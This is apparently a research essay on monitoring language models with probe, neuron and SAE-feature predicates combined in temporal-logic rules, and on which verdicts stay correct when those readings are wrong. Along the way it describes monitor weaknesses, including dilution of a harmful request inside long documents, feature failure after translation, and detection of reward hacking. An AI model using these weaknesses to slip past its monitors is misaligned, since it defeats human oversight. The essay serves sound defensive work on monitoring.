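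Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the 90% depends on how one counts weak activations. How they are counted also matters for a monitor that uses a threshold. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines. Lowering its threshold to catch more mentions of the Titanic would make the monitor flag other voyages and steam engines too.

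Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is encouraging for understanding models, but it concerns what a neuron adds to the model's output, whereas a monitor depends on when the neuron fires. In one of their examples, a neuron adds "John" both when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote one of the Gospels. A rule that used this neuron to detect password cracking would also respond to the question about the Bible.

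Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons directly as detectors of harmful text. Neurons chosen without any labelled training data generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than trained classifiers. They could therefore provide predicates for concepts that nobody has labelled yet. Larger models may require more neurons, however. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number grew about twentyfold.

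Ordinary probes have the best record as detectors. Kantamneni and colleagues compared them with probes built on SAE units across 113 datasets, and the SAE probes did better on 2.2%. The SAE probes also did no better on average when training data were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled, where they had been expected to help. Letting them use every token, instead of only the last, raised the 2.2% to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could do the same. Kantamneni and colleagues do not reject SAEs altogether. SAE units helped expose faults in two datasets, though ordinary probes exposed the same faults. Probes can also detect behaviours as well as topics. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that models show a clear internal signal when they cheat on how a task is scored, and that probes can detect it.

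### Errors that several features share

GAVEL computes all 23 concept scores with one network, from the same activations. A passage that produces activations unlike those in training can therefore distort several scores at once. LLMSymGuard's units also share one source. Its Token-Vote rule requires eight units to pass their thresholds on the same token, but about one harmless prompt in five still met the requirement.

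Adding a different kind of detector does not remove the problem if both detectors learn from the same data. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a dataset for telling human text from text written by ChatGPT. One SAE unit reached an AUC of 0.82, but it responds mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. An ordinary probe trained on the same dataset also responded most strongly to punctuation, so a rule requiring both detectors to agree would have given false confidence. Agreement can also mean that both are right. On CoLA, an SAE unit and an ordinary probe both flagged some sentences as ungrammatical despite their labels, and most of those sentences were ungrammatical.

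A detector that works from the text may share fewer errors with a probe. Combining Gemini's probe with the language model behind it gave a lower error than either alone, which suggests that the two fail on at least partly different prompts.

Errors on neighbouring tokens also have common causes. Attention carries information from earlier tokens forward, so one misleading phrase can affect many later activations, and GAVEL's probe processes five tokens at a time. Shared errors limit what a monitor gains by averaging over tokens, as some of the Gemini probes do over windows of ten. If the errors were independent and of similar size, averaging ten scores would cut the typical error to about a third (1/√10 ≈ 0.32). Averaging would not reduce an error common to all ten. Measuring how much GAVEL's errors are shared across tokens would require correct labels for individual tokens, which its developers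 did not collect.

### Error rates that change with the input

Prompt length alone can change whether a probe detects a harmful request. The simplest probes average a score over all the tokens in a prompt. Suppose 50 tokens of a harmful request score +4 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt whose average is above 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is (200 − 50)/100 = 1.5, so the probe flags it. If the same request is inside a document of 10,000 tokens, the average is (200 − 9,950)/10,000 ≈ −0.98, and the probe misses it.

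Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution, but a long harmless document then has more chances to produce one high score. Kramár and colleagues had trouble with a compromise between the two, a weighted average whose weights depend on the activations, because it raised too many false alarms on long prompts. Their alternative, called MultiMax, has several scoring directions v₁, …, v_H and adds up the highest score for each:

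f = Σₕ maxⱼ ( vₕ · yⱼ ),

where yⱼ is a processed version of the activation at token j. It was more accurate on long prompts than the older designs, even though the researchers had trained it only on shorter ones. Their best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro used as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. Conversations with several turns and jailbreaks remained partly unsolved. The team did not rely on a single error rate. It tracked false alarms on four kinds of harmless input and misses on five kinds of attack.

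Some features become less reliable when the language changes. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' SAE units detected the phrase "living room" in English prompts with an AUC of 0.99. After translation into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the unit did not respond to the phrase at all. Irrelevant units explained little of this weakness, since cutting an eight-unit probe down to its most relevant unit improved the AUC by only 0.024 in this task and 0.052 in another. Ordinary probes often performed better than SAE probes across eight datasets with changed language, names or style, but they can also fail, as truthfulness probes can when the task changes.

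GAVEL did well on the same kind of change. Rozenfeld and colleagues wrote their training sentences in English and tested four misuse categories in Spanish and Mandarin. Detection stayed at 86% or above, with false alarms on at most 2% of harmless conversations. For tax scams, detection was higher in Spanish (97%) and Mandarin (98%) than in English (86%). These results are good evidence that a probe can detect a concept across languages, although the rates still changed with the language.

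### Which sensor assumptions hold

Assuming a true value is reasonable for concepts that people can define and label, provided that the error rates allow for disputed labels. The assumption does not extend to the scores. Developers can also realistically assume a known error rate for one fixed monitor on one kind of input if they count errors per prompt or per conversation, where they have labels. They cannot realistically assume a useful worst-case limit on errors, because a feature can miss its concept completely, as the "living room" unit did in French.

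Features that read the same activations do not make independent errors. Whether errors are independent over time is mostly unmeasured, but the way models carry information forward makes it unlikely. Error rates are also clearly not fixed, since GAVEL's false-alarm rate was eleven times as high on one collection of ordinary conversations as on another. A guarantee for rules over activations therefore has to allow errors to occur together, and any error rate it uses has to come with a description of the inputs used to measure it.

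## Which verdicts stay correct when some features are read wrongly?

Alamdari and colleagues' monitor, TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), uses a language model to label which propositions hold at each step of an AI agent's log. Formula progression then uses those labels to evaluate a temporal rule. TRAC works from text rather than activations, but its labeller can make mistakes just as a probe can, so its soundness theorem is a good place to start.

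The theorem applies only if no relevant label is wrong or missing. For a probe, that would mean no false firings and no misses.

Even with perfect labels, TRAC can return "undecided" when the answer is already settled. The formula "eventually p, or always not p" is true of every trace, but progression rewrites each half separately, so TRAC returns "undecided" until p occurs. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this gap and cite an earlier argument that such formulas are rare in practice.

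### TRAC with imperfect labels

The researchers tested TRAC on logs of language-model agents in three text environments, where the agents delivered packages by truck, cooked a meal or used a thermometer. The truck task had 27 rules, such as "package 2 should be delivered before package 1". They compared TRAC with language models that judged the whole log directly, across 40 runs per method.

TRAC had the highest F1 scores, and with small models as labellers it beat much larger models used as judges. Giving the judges perfect labels for every step didn't reliably help, which suggests that their errors came more from tracking the timing of events than from recognising them. In a separate test on made-up traces, smaller models began to fail at "A, and later B" when about ten steps separated the two events. The strongest models tested had no trouble with that formula but got worse on a more complex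 one.

None of the labellers met the theorem's conditions. They labelled 98–99% of propositions correctly in the thermometer task, 87–99% in the cooking task and only 77–79% in the truck task. Accuracy in the truck task hardly varied between a 7-billion-parameter model and the largest models tested, so a lack of ability is probably not the cause. Some of the truck rules depend on facts that a single action doesn't reveal, such as whether a loading area is free, and all the labellers may have made errors on the same ones.

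The correct answers in this comparison came from running TRAC on labels that ordinary code computed from the state of the environment. TRAC could therefore be marked wrong only because of wrong labels, whereas the judges could also make reasoning errors. The experiment is good evidence for separating labelling from logic, but it doesn't extend the theorem to imperfect labels.

Alamdari and colleagues also used a version of TRAC to prevent violations. It sampled possible continuations and intervened when it predicted a violation within three steps, for example by reminding the agent of the rule. For every combination of model and environment, at least one type of intervention reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. No theorem guarantees these measured improvements.

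### Damaged traces and trustworthy verdicts

A different approach is to accept that the trace contains errors and work out which verdicts are still correct. In *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?*, Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister (2021) developed the theory for monitors that receive their data over a poor connection. One of their examples is a Mars rover whose messages arrive out of order, some of them days late.

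They define a *mutation* as a set of pairs (σ, σ′), where σ is the original trace and σ′ is a trace that the monitor might receive instead. The four basic mutations are loss of a step, reordering of two neighbours, stutter (a repeated step) and corruption of a step's contents. Two definitions follow:

- A formula is *immune* to a mutation if σ and σ′ get the same verdict for every pair.
- A verdict v is *trustworthy* if, for every pair, σ also gets v whenever σ′ does.

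A formula is immune exactly when all its verdicts are trustworthy. Judging each verdict separately is useful when only one is safe to act on. For example, if steps can be lost, the verdict "satisfied" for "eventually p" is trustworthy, since losing steps cannot create a p. The verdict "undecided" is not trustworthy, because the only p may have been in a lost step.

The table shows which verdicts are trustworthy for four formulas. "Not p until init" means that p must not occur before init does.

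| Formula | Stutter | Reordering | Loss | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventually p | all | all | "satisfied" | none |
| Never p | all | all | "violated" | none |
| Not p until init | all | "undecided" only | "undecided" is unsafe, as are both others | none |
| p holds at the second step | neither definite verdict | neither definite verdict | neither definite verdict | neither definite verdict |

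GAVEL's phishing rule depends only on which concepts appeared in the conversation. Repeating or reordering steps does not change that set, and losing steps can only shrink it, so alarms remain trustworthy under all three mutations. A monitor that read only every tenth token to save computation would therefore raise alarms as reliable as those of a monitor that read every token with the same predicates, though it would miss more violations.

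Kauffman and colleagues also prove that a formula immune to one mutation is immune to any number of them. Suppose one mutation turns trace σ₁ into σ₂ and a second turns σ₂ into σ₃. Immunity covers every possible trace, including σ₂, so neither mutation changes the verdict. The same argument works for a single trustworthy verdict. Checking one mutation at a time is therefore enough.

### Why unrestricted corruption rules out every useful verdict

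For corruption, this theorem implies that an immune verdict can depend only on the length of the trace, not on what the model did. Changing at most n steps, one at a time, turns any trace of length n into any other trace of that length. A formula that is immune to one corruption is immune to all of these changes, so it gives both traces the same verdict.

With the three standard verdicts, the only formulas immune to misread features are those with the same verdict on every trace. Their verdict cannot vary even with the trace's length. Suppose a formula's verdict is "violated" on every trace of ten steps. Every infinite trace starts with ten steps, so every infinite trace violates the formula, and the verdict should have been "violated" before the first step. The same reasoning applies to "satisfied".

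So if a formula can have different verdicts, neither "violated" nor "satisfied" is trustworthy under corruption. Kauffman and colleagues state the result for "undecided" as well, but that case has trivial exceptions. For example, the formula "p holds at the third step" is undecided on every two-step trace, however badly the monitor misreads those two steps.

A misread feature corrupts the trace, so under the theory no rule or algorithm can give a guarantee that holds for all possible probe errors. Kauffman and colleagues suggest defining narrower mutations where engineers know more about the channel. For feature predicates, such a mutation could limit how many readings are wrong, which ones can be wrong, or in which direction.

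### At most k wrong readings

Suppose at most k readings in a conversation are wrong, where a reading is the value of one predicate on one token. The true trace then differs from the received one in at most k places, so a verdict is certain if every trace within k changes of the received one gets the same verdict.

The number of mutations, k, matters for this test, although for immunity one mutation was as bad as any number. Immunity is a property of a formula across all traces, while this test concerns only the trace the monitor received. The same formula can have verdicts that are easy to change on some traces and hard to change on others.

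The test can be written in EDMon, the logic that Ferguson and colleagues introduced in 2026 to compare theories of noisy monitoring. In EDMon, D A means that the trace so far settles A, whatever comes next, and [cor] A means that A holds whether or not corruption changes one step. Repeating the second operator k times gives

[cor]ᵏ D A,

which means that A is settled even if any k steps are wrong. Ferguson and colleagues prove that D and [cor] can swap places, so it makes no difference whether a monitor considers the possible futures or the possible errors first. EDMon counts wrong steps, and one step can contain several wrong readings.

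A monitor doesn't have to list all the possible traces. For each state that the rule could be in, it can store the smallest number of wrong readings that would put the true trace in that state. The phishing rule has four such states, depending on whether "Create Content" (c8) and one of the three request concepts (c2, c6 or c20) have appeared. Here are the numbers for the parcel message, in which the probe reads c8 on "parcel", "hold" and "Click", and c2 on "Click" and "link":

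| After token | Neither appeared | Only c8 | Only a request | Both: alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parcel | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| hold | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Click | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| link | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

At "Click", one wrong reading could explain the alarm, because c2 has appeared only once. At "link", a false alarm would require at least two wrong readings, so the alarm is certain to be correct if at most one reading is wrong (k = 1). In general, the alarm is certain to be correct when both c8 and the request concepts have more than k positive readings. Similarly, if 11 units pass their thresholds under LLMSymGuard's at-least-k rule and the cut-off is 8, the alarm is still correct even if three of those units fired falsely.

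Repeated evidence can strengthen an alarm, but a long harmless conversation doesn't make the absence of an alarm more reliable, because two misses, one of c8 and one of a request, would still be enough to hide a violation. For k = 2 or more, the monitor can therefore never certify that the phishing rule was not met.

Justifying a value of k is the hard part. If 0.2% of probe readings are wrong, a 500-token conversation with four predicates read at each token will contain four errors on average, and some conversations will contain many more. Errors can also share a cause, so the c2 readings on "Click" and "link", which seemed to confirm each other, could both be wrong for the same reason.

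### Errors in only one direction

Some guarantees need no limit on the number of errors, provided that all the errors go the same way. Consider a rule built from predicates with "and", "or", "eventually", "always" and "until", but without "not". Changing a predicate from false to true can never make such a rule false. This is obvious for a single predicate, and each of the operators preserves it. Two results follow:

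- If the only errors are misses, every alarm is right. The true trace contains all the positive readings that the monitor saw and perhaps more, so it also satisfies the rule.
- If the only errors are false firings, silence is right. The true trace contains no positive readings beyond those that the monitor saw, and even those were not enough for an alarm.

None of GAVEL's nine rules contains "not", so both results apply to them. A developer can move a probe towards the first case by raising its threshold, which reduces false firings but increases misses. However, no threshold is known to remove all false firings, and a feature that responds to the wrong concept may fire with a very high score.

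An alarm can be correct even if some of the positive readings are wrong. The phishing alarm is right if c8 was actually present on one token and a request on another, so an auditor can confirm it by checking two readings. But to confirm that silence was correct in a 500-token conversation where c8 has appeared, the auditor has to check for all three request concepts on every token, which takes 1,500 readings.

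Adding "not" before a predicate reverses the effect of misreading it. Suppose a developer narrows GAVEL's election rule to "create content and electoral politics and not neutral information". Missing "neutral information" can now cause a false alarm. For every alarm to be guaranteed correct, the first two predicates must never fire falsely, and the third must never miss.

### Marking doubtful readings as unknown

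A monitor can also admit that it doesn't know a value. The Gemini probes' two thresholds suggest a simple way to do this: scores above the upper threshold count as true, scores below the lower one as false, and anything in between as unknown. The usual rules for combining such values are:

- "False and unknown" is false, and "true or unknown" is true, because the unknown value makes no difference.
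- "True and unknown" and "false or unknown" are both unknown.

The parcel message has "Click/Enter" scores of 0.46 and 0.47, which a single threshold of 0.5 would miss. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, the rule becomes "true and (unknown or false or false)", which is unknown, so the monitor can pass the conversation to a person or a stronger model.

Ferrando and Malvone build this idea into temporal logic. They replace each proposition p with two new ones, p⊤ for "p is known to be true" and p⊥ for "p is known to be false", and rewrite the formula so that "not p" becomes p⊥. In their rover example, the monitor now needs a positive report that a barrel has no cut. The rewritten formula contains no "not", so extra knowledge can only add to what the monitor can conclude.

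A definite verdict is guaranteed to be right if every reading marked true or false is right, whatever the values of the doubtful readings. The guarantee does not cover complete failures that make confident readings wrong, such as that of the "living room" unit in French.

A wide band of unknown scores helps the monitor avoid unsupported verdicts, but it can also send a large share of harmless conversations to review. If 1% of tokens fall into the band for a request concept, a 500-token conversation will contain about five of them. Once c8 has appeared, a single unknown request is enough to change the verdict from no alarm to "unknown" for the rest of the conversation.

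### Keeping track of how unknowns are related

Combining unknown values one at a time can lose information. If p is unknown, "p or not p" comes out as unknown, although it must be true. Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez avoid this in *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (2022) by giving each unknown a name and keeping the equations that contain it.

Their first example adds up the last three readings of a computer's load and requires the total to be at most 15. The first reading, x, is missing, but the monitor may assume that it lies between 1 and 5. The next readings are 4, 5 and 7. A monitor that stores only ranges calculates as follows:

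1. After three readings, the total x + 4 + 5 is between 10 and 14.
2. The fourth reading adds 7 and removes x. Adding 7 gives a range of 17 to 21, and subtracting something between 1 and 5 gives 12 to 20.
3. This range includes values on both sides of 15, so the monitor can't reach a verdict.

The symbolic monitor calculates x + 9 + 7 − x = 16. The unknown cancels, and the rule is certainly violated.

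The same method works for yes-or-no values. In another example, the values of a and b are both unknown, but the monitor can derive that they are always opposites, so it can conclude that "a or b" is true. Kallwies and colleagues call a monitor *sound* if everything it concludes follows from the specification, the readings and the assumptions, and *perfect* if it also draws every such conclusion about the current step.

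Perfect monitoring could require ever more memory, because each new unknown adds to the equations. Kallwies and colleagues prove that a fixed amount of memory is enough if all the values are yes-or-no, since m such values have at most 2ᵐ combinations. Fixed memory is also enough for purely linear arithmetic, but not always for specifications that mix arithmetic with comparisons. Rules over feature predicates use only yes-or-no values, so fixed memory is enough for them. A rule that works with the scores themselves and compares them with thresholds may be a mixed specification, for which the proposed fixed-memory method is sound but can miss some conclusions.

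In a test on heart recordings, the researchers replaced 20% of the values with ranges of ±20%, and the symbolic monitor still found every heartbeat correctly. The range-based monitor lost accuracy even with 5% of the values uncertain, and never recovered after a burst of missing values. But for car emissions, the two methods reached the same final verdicts when the monitor had a range for each uncertain value, so the symbolic monitor's extra precision doesn't always matter.

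The prototype took 25 milliseconds per event for emissions and 97 for heart recordings. GAVEL's main test model takes about 32 milliseconds per token, so running a 97-millisecond check on every token would be impractical. However, rules over a few predicates should be much easier to solve.

The benefit depends on the assumed relations being true. GAVEL's concepts can overlap, so its monitor can't treat one as ruling out another. An incorrect assumption is more dangerous than an unknown value, because the monitor will reach definite verdicts based on it.

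### Combining features with an exact log

When a model works as an agent, a monitor can detect some events without a probe. The software that runs the agent can record every tool call exactly, including its arguments. Alamdari and colleagues mention a rule for financial applications that requires human authorisation for transactions above $10,000. If people authorise these transactions by pressing a button, the software can log that too.

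Suppose a bank adds a second condition: the agent must not make a payment because of an instruction hidden in a web page. The log can't show why the agent made a payment, so the bank trains a probe for this, with the feature predicate F. The monitor raises an alarm at a step if

T ∧ (A ∨ F),

where T means that the agent makes a payment at this step, and A means that the payment needs authorisation and has none. T and A are exact, and F is uncertain. To find out whether F matters, the monitor evaluates the rule with F false and again with F true:

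| What the log shows | If F is false | If F is true | Does the probe matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | no alarm | no alarm | no |
| $12,000, not authorised | alarm | alarm | no |
| $12,000, authorised | no alarm | alarm | yes |
| $40, no authorisation needed | no alarm | alarm | yes |

In the first two rows, the verdict is correct no matter how unreliable the probe is. If an agent takes 200 steps and makes five payments, one of them large and unauthorised, only four of the 200 probe readings can affect a verdict. The bank could have a person or a stronger model check all four.

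A monitor can settle further cases by using relations between unknowns. Suppose customers must answer yes or no to each payment, and probes read the answer from the conversation. The policy forbids any payment that the customer declined, and any payment above $10,000 even if the customer approved it. A logged payment of $12,000 therefore violates the policy if the customer either declined or approved it. If both readings are unknown, evaluating them separately gives "unknown", but a symbolic monitor that encodes the fact that the customer gave exactly one of the two answers can raise the alarm with certainty.

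The timing of the uncertain feature also matters. If the bank instead forbids any payment after the agent has followed a hidden instruction, the verdict on a payment at step 200 depends on every earlier reading of F, and a single false firing at step 3 would make every later payment raise an alarm. The log still guarantees no alarm without a payment, but it no longer limits how many probe readings can affect a verdict.

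All of this assumes the log is complete. If the agent can also pay by typing into a web browser or running a command, some payments will be missing from the log, and "no payment" will be as uncertain as any other reading.

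## Can a safety margin in the scores absorb errors in the features?

A yes-or-no reading doesn't record how close the score was to its threshold. A monitor that records this distance can report the margin by which a rule holds, and that margin may be larger than the errors in the scores.

*Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) illustrates the idea with two signals that both meet the requirement "if the signal drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units". One barely meets it, and a little noise makes it fail. A monitor that outputs only "true" or "false" gives both signals the same verdict.

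### Computing the margin of a rule

A robustness value separates the two cases, because its size gives the margin by which a formula holds or fails. Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, define it for signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL whose predicates compare numbers with thresholds:

| Formula | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| Predicate | score minus threshold |
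| not A | value of A with its sign changed |
| A and B | smaller of the two values |
| A or B | larger of the two values |
| always A | smallest value of A from now on |
| eventually A | largest value of A from now on |

Computing the value of "p until q" also requires only minima and maxima. A positive value means the formula is true, a negative value means it is false, and zero is inconclusive.

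The phishing rule requires "Create Content" (c8) and one of three request concepts at some point in the conversation. Here are its values for the parcel message, with thresholds of 0.5 and assuming that "Click/Enter" is always the highest-scoring request concept:

| After token | Best margin so far, c8 | Best margin so far, request | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| parcel | 0.31 | −0.46 | −0.46 |
| hold | 0.31 | −0.41 | −0.41 |
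| Click | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| link | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The alarm has a margin of 0.31. If "Click/Enter" had scored only 0.46 and 0.47, the final value would have been −0.03. The monitor would not have raised an alarm, but an operator could see that the value was close to the threshold.

These values take very little computation, since the monitor only has to store the highest score so far for each concept. For STL in general, *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, 2013) gives an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the signal.

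### Why the errors do not add up

Suppose that every score is within ε of its true value at every step. Then the robustness value of every formula is also within ε of its true value. The proof starts with single predicates and works up to larger formulas:

1. **Predicates.** Subtracting the same threshold from the score and from its true value leaves the difference between them unchanged.
2. **"Not".** Changing both signs also leaves the size of the difference unchanged.
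3. **"And" and "always".** Let a₁, …, aₙ be the true values of the parts and b₁, …, bₙ the computed ones, with each bᵢ within ε of aᵢ. If aⱼ is the smallest true value, then min b ≤ bⱼ ≤ aⱼ + ε = min a + ε. Swapping a and b gives min a ≤ min b + ε, so the two minima differ by at most ε.
4. **"Or" and "eventually".** The same argument works for maxima.
5. **"Until".** Its value is a maximum of minima, so steps 3 and 4 cover it.

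No step increases the error, so the error is still at most ε, even for a formula with hundreds of predicates. If the computed value is further than ε from zero, the true value has the same sign and the verdict is correct. Donzé and Maler state this result for predicate scores, and Fainekos and Pappas prove a version for the underlying signals.

The parcel alarm is therefore correct if every score is within 0.3 of its true value, even if all the scores are wrong in the same direction. Errors that several features share undermine methods that assume independence, but they do not affect this guarantee. A limit on the number of wrong readings instead allows errors of any size, but only in a few readings.

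The proof depends on minima and maxima, but GAVEL's graded score is a geometric mean, which can magnify errors near zero. If one concept scores 0.9 and the other moves from 0 to 0.01, the minimum moves by 0.01, but the geometric mean moves from 0 to √(0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.095. A small error can have a larger effect in a longer rule. With three concepts, two of them at 1, the same change moves the geometric mean from 0 to about 0.22.

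Probes and SAE units may use very different scales, so a single ε may not suit them all. A developer can instead divide each predicate's margin by that predicate's own error limit. The same proof still works, and a verdict is correct if the combined value is more than 1 away from zero.

### When the margin is too cautious

Fainekos and Pappas show that the computed margin can be smaller than the real one but never larger. For example, if a signal x stays at 0 and the rule is "at every moment, x is between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1", the signal could move by almost 2 in either direction without breaking the rule, but the computed margin is only 1. The calculation does not account for the fact that both conditions depend on the same x, so a change of about 1 cannot break both at once.

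For rules without "not", such as GAVEL's nine, the margin is exact if the scores can vary freely. For example, lowering every score by slightly more than 0.31 would cancel the parcel alarm. But GAVEL computes all its scores from the same activations, so some combinations of changes may be impossible and the real margin may be larger.

The margin also does not increase with repeated evidence. One token with a score of 0.9 gives the "eventually" operator the same value as fifty such tokens. *A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2022) criticises robustness-based monitoring for this reason and calls its verdicts extremely pessimistic.

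Another weakness is that a signal can have the same margin whether it meets a deadline early or at the last moment. Donzé and Maler therefore define a second measure, time robustness, which is how far events could shift in time without changing the verdict. This could help with rules about the order of concepts, since it is often unclear which token begins a threat or a request.

### Where the error limit would come from

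For a physical sensor, the manufacturer supplies ε. Finkbeiner and colleagues treat the sensor's data sheet as a contract, and their monitor's conclusions hold only if the sensor meets it. Data sheets often list two kinds of error: a fixed offset that affects every reading equally, and random noise that varies between readings.

Separating fixed offset from noise can settle cases that a single ε leaves open. Suppose a sensor reads 5.5 and then 4.8, with a fixed offset of at most 1 and no noise. The rule requires the first true value to be above 5 or the second to be below 5. Either condition alone is uncertain. But the first fails only if the sensor reads at least 0.5 too high, and the second fails only if it reads at least 0.2 too low. The same offset cannot cause both failures, so the rule certainly holds.

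A probe has no data sheet, but for a linear probe a developer can calculate the effect of a small numerical disturbance. Such a probe computes z = w·x + b, where x is the activation, w holds the weights and b is a constant, and then usually converts z to a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If no entry of x changes by more than Δ, then

|z′ − z| ≤ Δ · Σ|wᵢ|.

The sigmoid's slope is at most ¼, so the score changes by at most a quarter of this amount. For example, take an activation with 4,096 entries and weights that are all 0.01 or −0.01, so that Σ|wᵢ| is about 41. Rounding errors of up to 0.001 per entry can move the score by at most about 0.01, which is well within the parcel alarm's margin. Errors of up to 0.1 per entry give a limit of 1.02, which rules nothing out because scores range only from 0 to 1.

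If the developer knows the overall length of the disturbance, |z′ − z| is at most that length times the length of w, which is 0.64 here. Such a factor is called a Lipschitz constant. For a probe with several layers, like GAVEL's, multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid but often very loose limit. Some SAEs have no such constant because they keep only a fixed number of the largest units and set the rest to zero, so a tiny change can make a unit lose its whole value.

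These limits cover changes in an activation, such as rounding differences between two kinds of hardware. They do not limit the error in using a score to tell whether a concept is present, and a safety rule needs that limit.

Suppose the true value is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and the threshold is 0.5. A wrong reading puts the score on the wrong side of the threshold, so it is off by at least 0.5. Scores stay between 0 and 1, so no margin can be larger than 0.5. If the probe ever makes a mistake, then ε is at least 0.5 and the theorem cannot confirm any verdict. The theorem can confirm verdicts only when ε is below 0.5, and in that case the probe makes no mistakes for the margin to absorb.

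Using two thresholds does not solve this, because some mistakes have extreme scores, as the "living room" unit's mistakes did in French. Calibration data can limit such errors with a stated probability, but not in the worst case.

### Checking a classifier over a whole region

A developer can ask whether a classifier gives the right answer throughout a region of activations, instead of asking how wrong one score could be. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) do this in *Beyond Red-Teaming* for guardrail classifiers, which label text as harmful or harmless. They trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, to detect toxic text. Each classifier ends in a linear probe with a sigmoid, so the method also applies to linear probes inside a monitored model.

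The researchers collected the final activations of 10,000 toxic exchanges and enclosed them in a box, which gives each coordinate a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ. The lowest value of z anywhere in the box is

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

Each coordinate takes whichever limit makes the sum smaller. If σ(z_min) is above the threshold, the classifier detects every point in the box. The check is exact and takes one pass through the coordinates. It also gives the disturbance limit above if the box extends Δ on each side of a single activation.

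All three classifiers failed the check in every configuration, whether the researchers used one box or several smaller ones. Each time, a supposedly harmful region contained a point that the classifier would label harmless.

Such a point may not correspond to any real text. Suppose activations have two coordinates, with z = 2x₁ − x₂ and a threshold of 0.5 on the score. Two harmful prompts have activations (1, 0) and (3, 4). Both give z = 2 and a score of 0.88, so the classifier detects both. The smallest upright box around them also contains the corner (1, 4), where z = −2 and the score is 0.12, so the box fails the check even though no prompt has those activations.

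Kezins and colleagues rotate their boxes to fit the data more tightly. This would solve the problem in this example, but a tight fit is much harder with thousands of coordinates. A box in 4,096 dimensions has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ corners, and the worst one combines the least favourable value of every coordinate. Possibly no prompt ever produces that combination. The researchers cannot check by reading the prompt, because there is no way to turn such a point back into text.

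The classifiers did miss some of the 10,000 toxic exchanges, however. Scores fell as low as 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, against thresholds of 0.48, 0.37 and 0.80. A single box around all the exchanges fails verification if the classifier misses even one of them. Running the classifier on the same exchanges would have revealed these misses without formal verification.

A successful check would also have covered less than it seems. When the researchers built a box for Llama from 9,900 harmful exchanges, it contained only 23 of 100 new ones. They attribute this to the way Llama spreads out its representations of harm, but they also mention the number of dimensions, which could explain much of the shortfall. On any given coordinate, the chance that a new example falls outside the range of 9,900 earlier ones is 2/9,901. With 4,096 coordinates, a new example would fall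 outside the range on 0.83 of them on average, and if the coordinates were independent, only about 44% of new examples would fall inside the box.

### Probabilistic coverage

The second method in *Beyond Red-Teaming* replaces the box with one or more Gaussian clouds, which are bell-shaped distributions in many dimensions. If activations follow such a cloud, z follows an ordinary bell curve, and a short formula gives the share of the cloud that lies above the threshold. The researchers call this share the certified coverage. They calculated it for a threshold that balanced misses against false alarms, and for a lower one that caught all 100 harmful test prompts:

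| Classifier | Coverage, balanced threshold | Test prompts detected, balanced threshold | Coverage, lower threshold | Harmless test prompts flagged, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 85% | 98% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 100% | 80% | 3% |
| BERT | 55% | 86% | 100% | 59% |

The two thresholds are the same for Llama. The last column follows from the precision the researchers report on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

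Coverage is exact for the Gaussian clouds, but it applies to real prompts only if the clouds fit them well. The test results suggest they don't, since Llama has lower coverage than GPT-2 but detected more of the test prompts, and BERT detected 86% with a coverage of only 55%. The clouds for Llama also ignore correlations between coordinates, because 10,000 examples are too few to estimate all the correlations among thousands of coordinates.

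BERT's 100% coverage is of little use, because at that threshold the classifier flagged 59 of the 100 harmless prompts.

### Monitoring neuron patterns

An older approach checks whether a network's activations resemble those seen in training, without using concepts. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) developed it for image classifiers in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*. For each class, their monitor records which neurons in a late layer are on for every correctly classified training image. It raises an alarm if a new image's pattern differs from every recorded pattern for the predicted class in more than γ neurons.

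They call the result a "sure guarantee". When the monitor raises an alarm, no recorded pattern is within γ neurons of the new one. This holds without any assumption about probability, but it doesn't follow that the classification is wrong. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the choice of γ had a large effect:

| γ | Images that raise an alarm | Alarms that are real misclassifications |
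|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.7% |

The classifier misclassified 1.19% of the images. Based on these figures, the monitor caught about 69% of the mistakes at γ = 0 but only about 16% at γ = 2. Raising γ far enough would make every pattern acceptable, and the guarantee would hold only because the monitor never raised an alarm.

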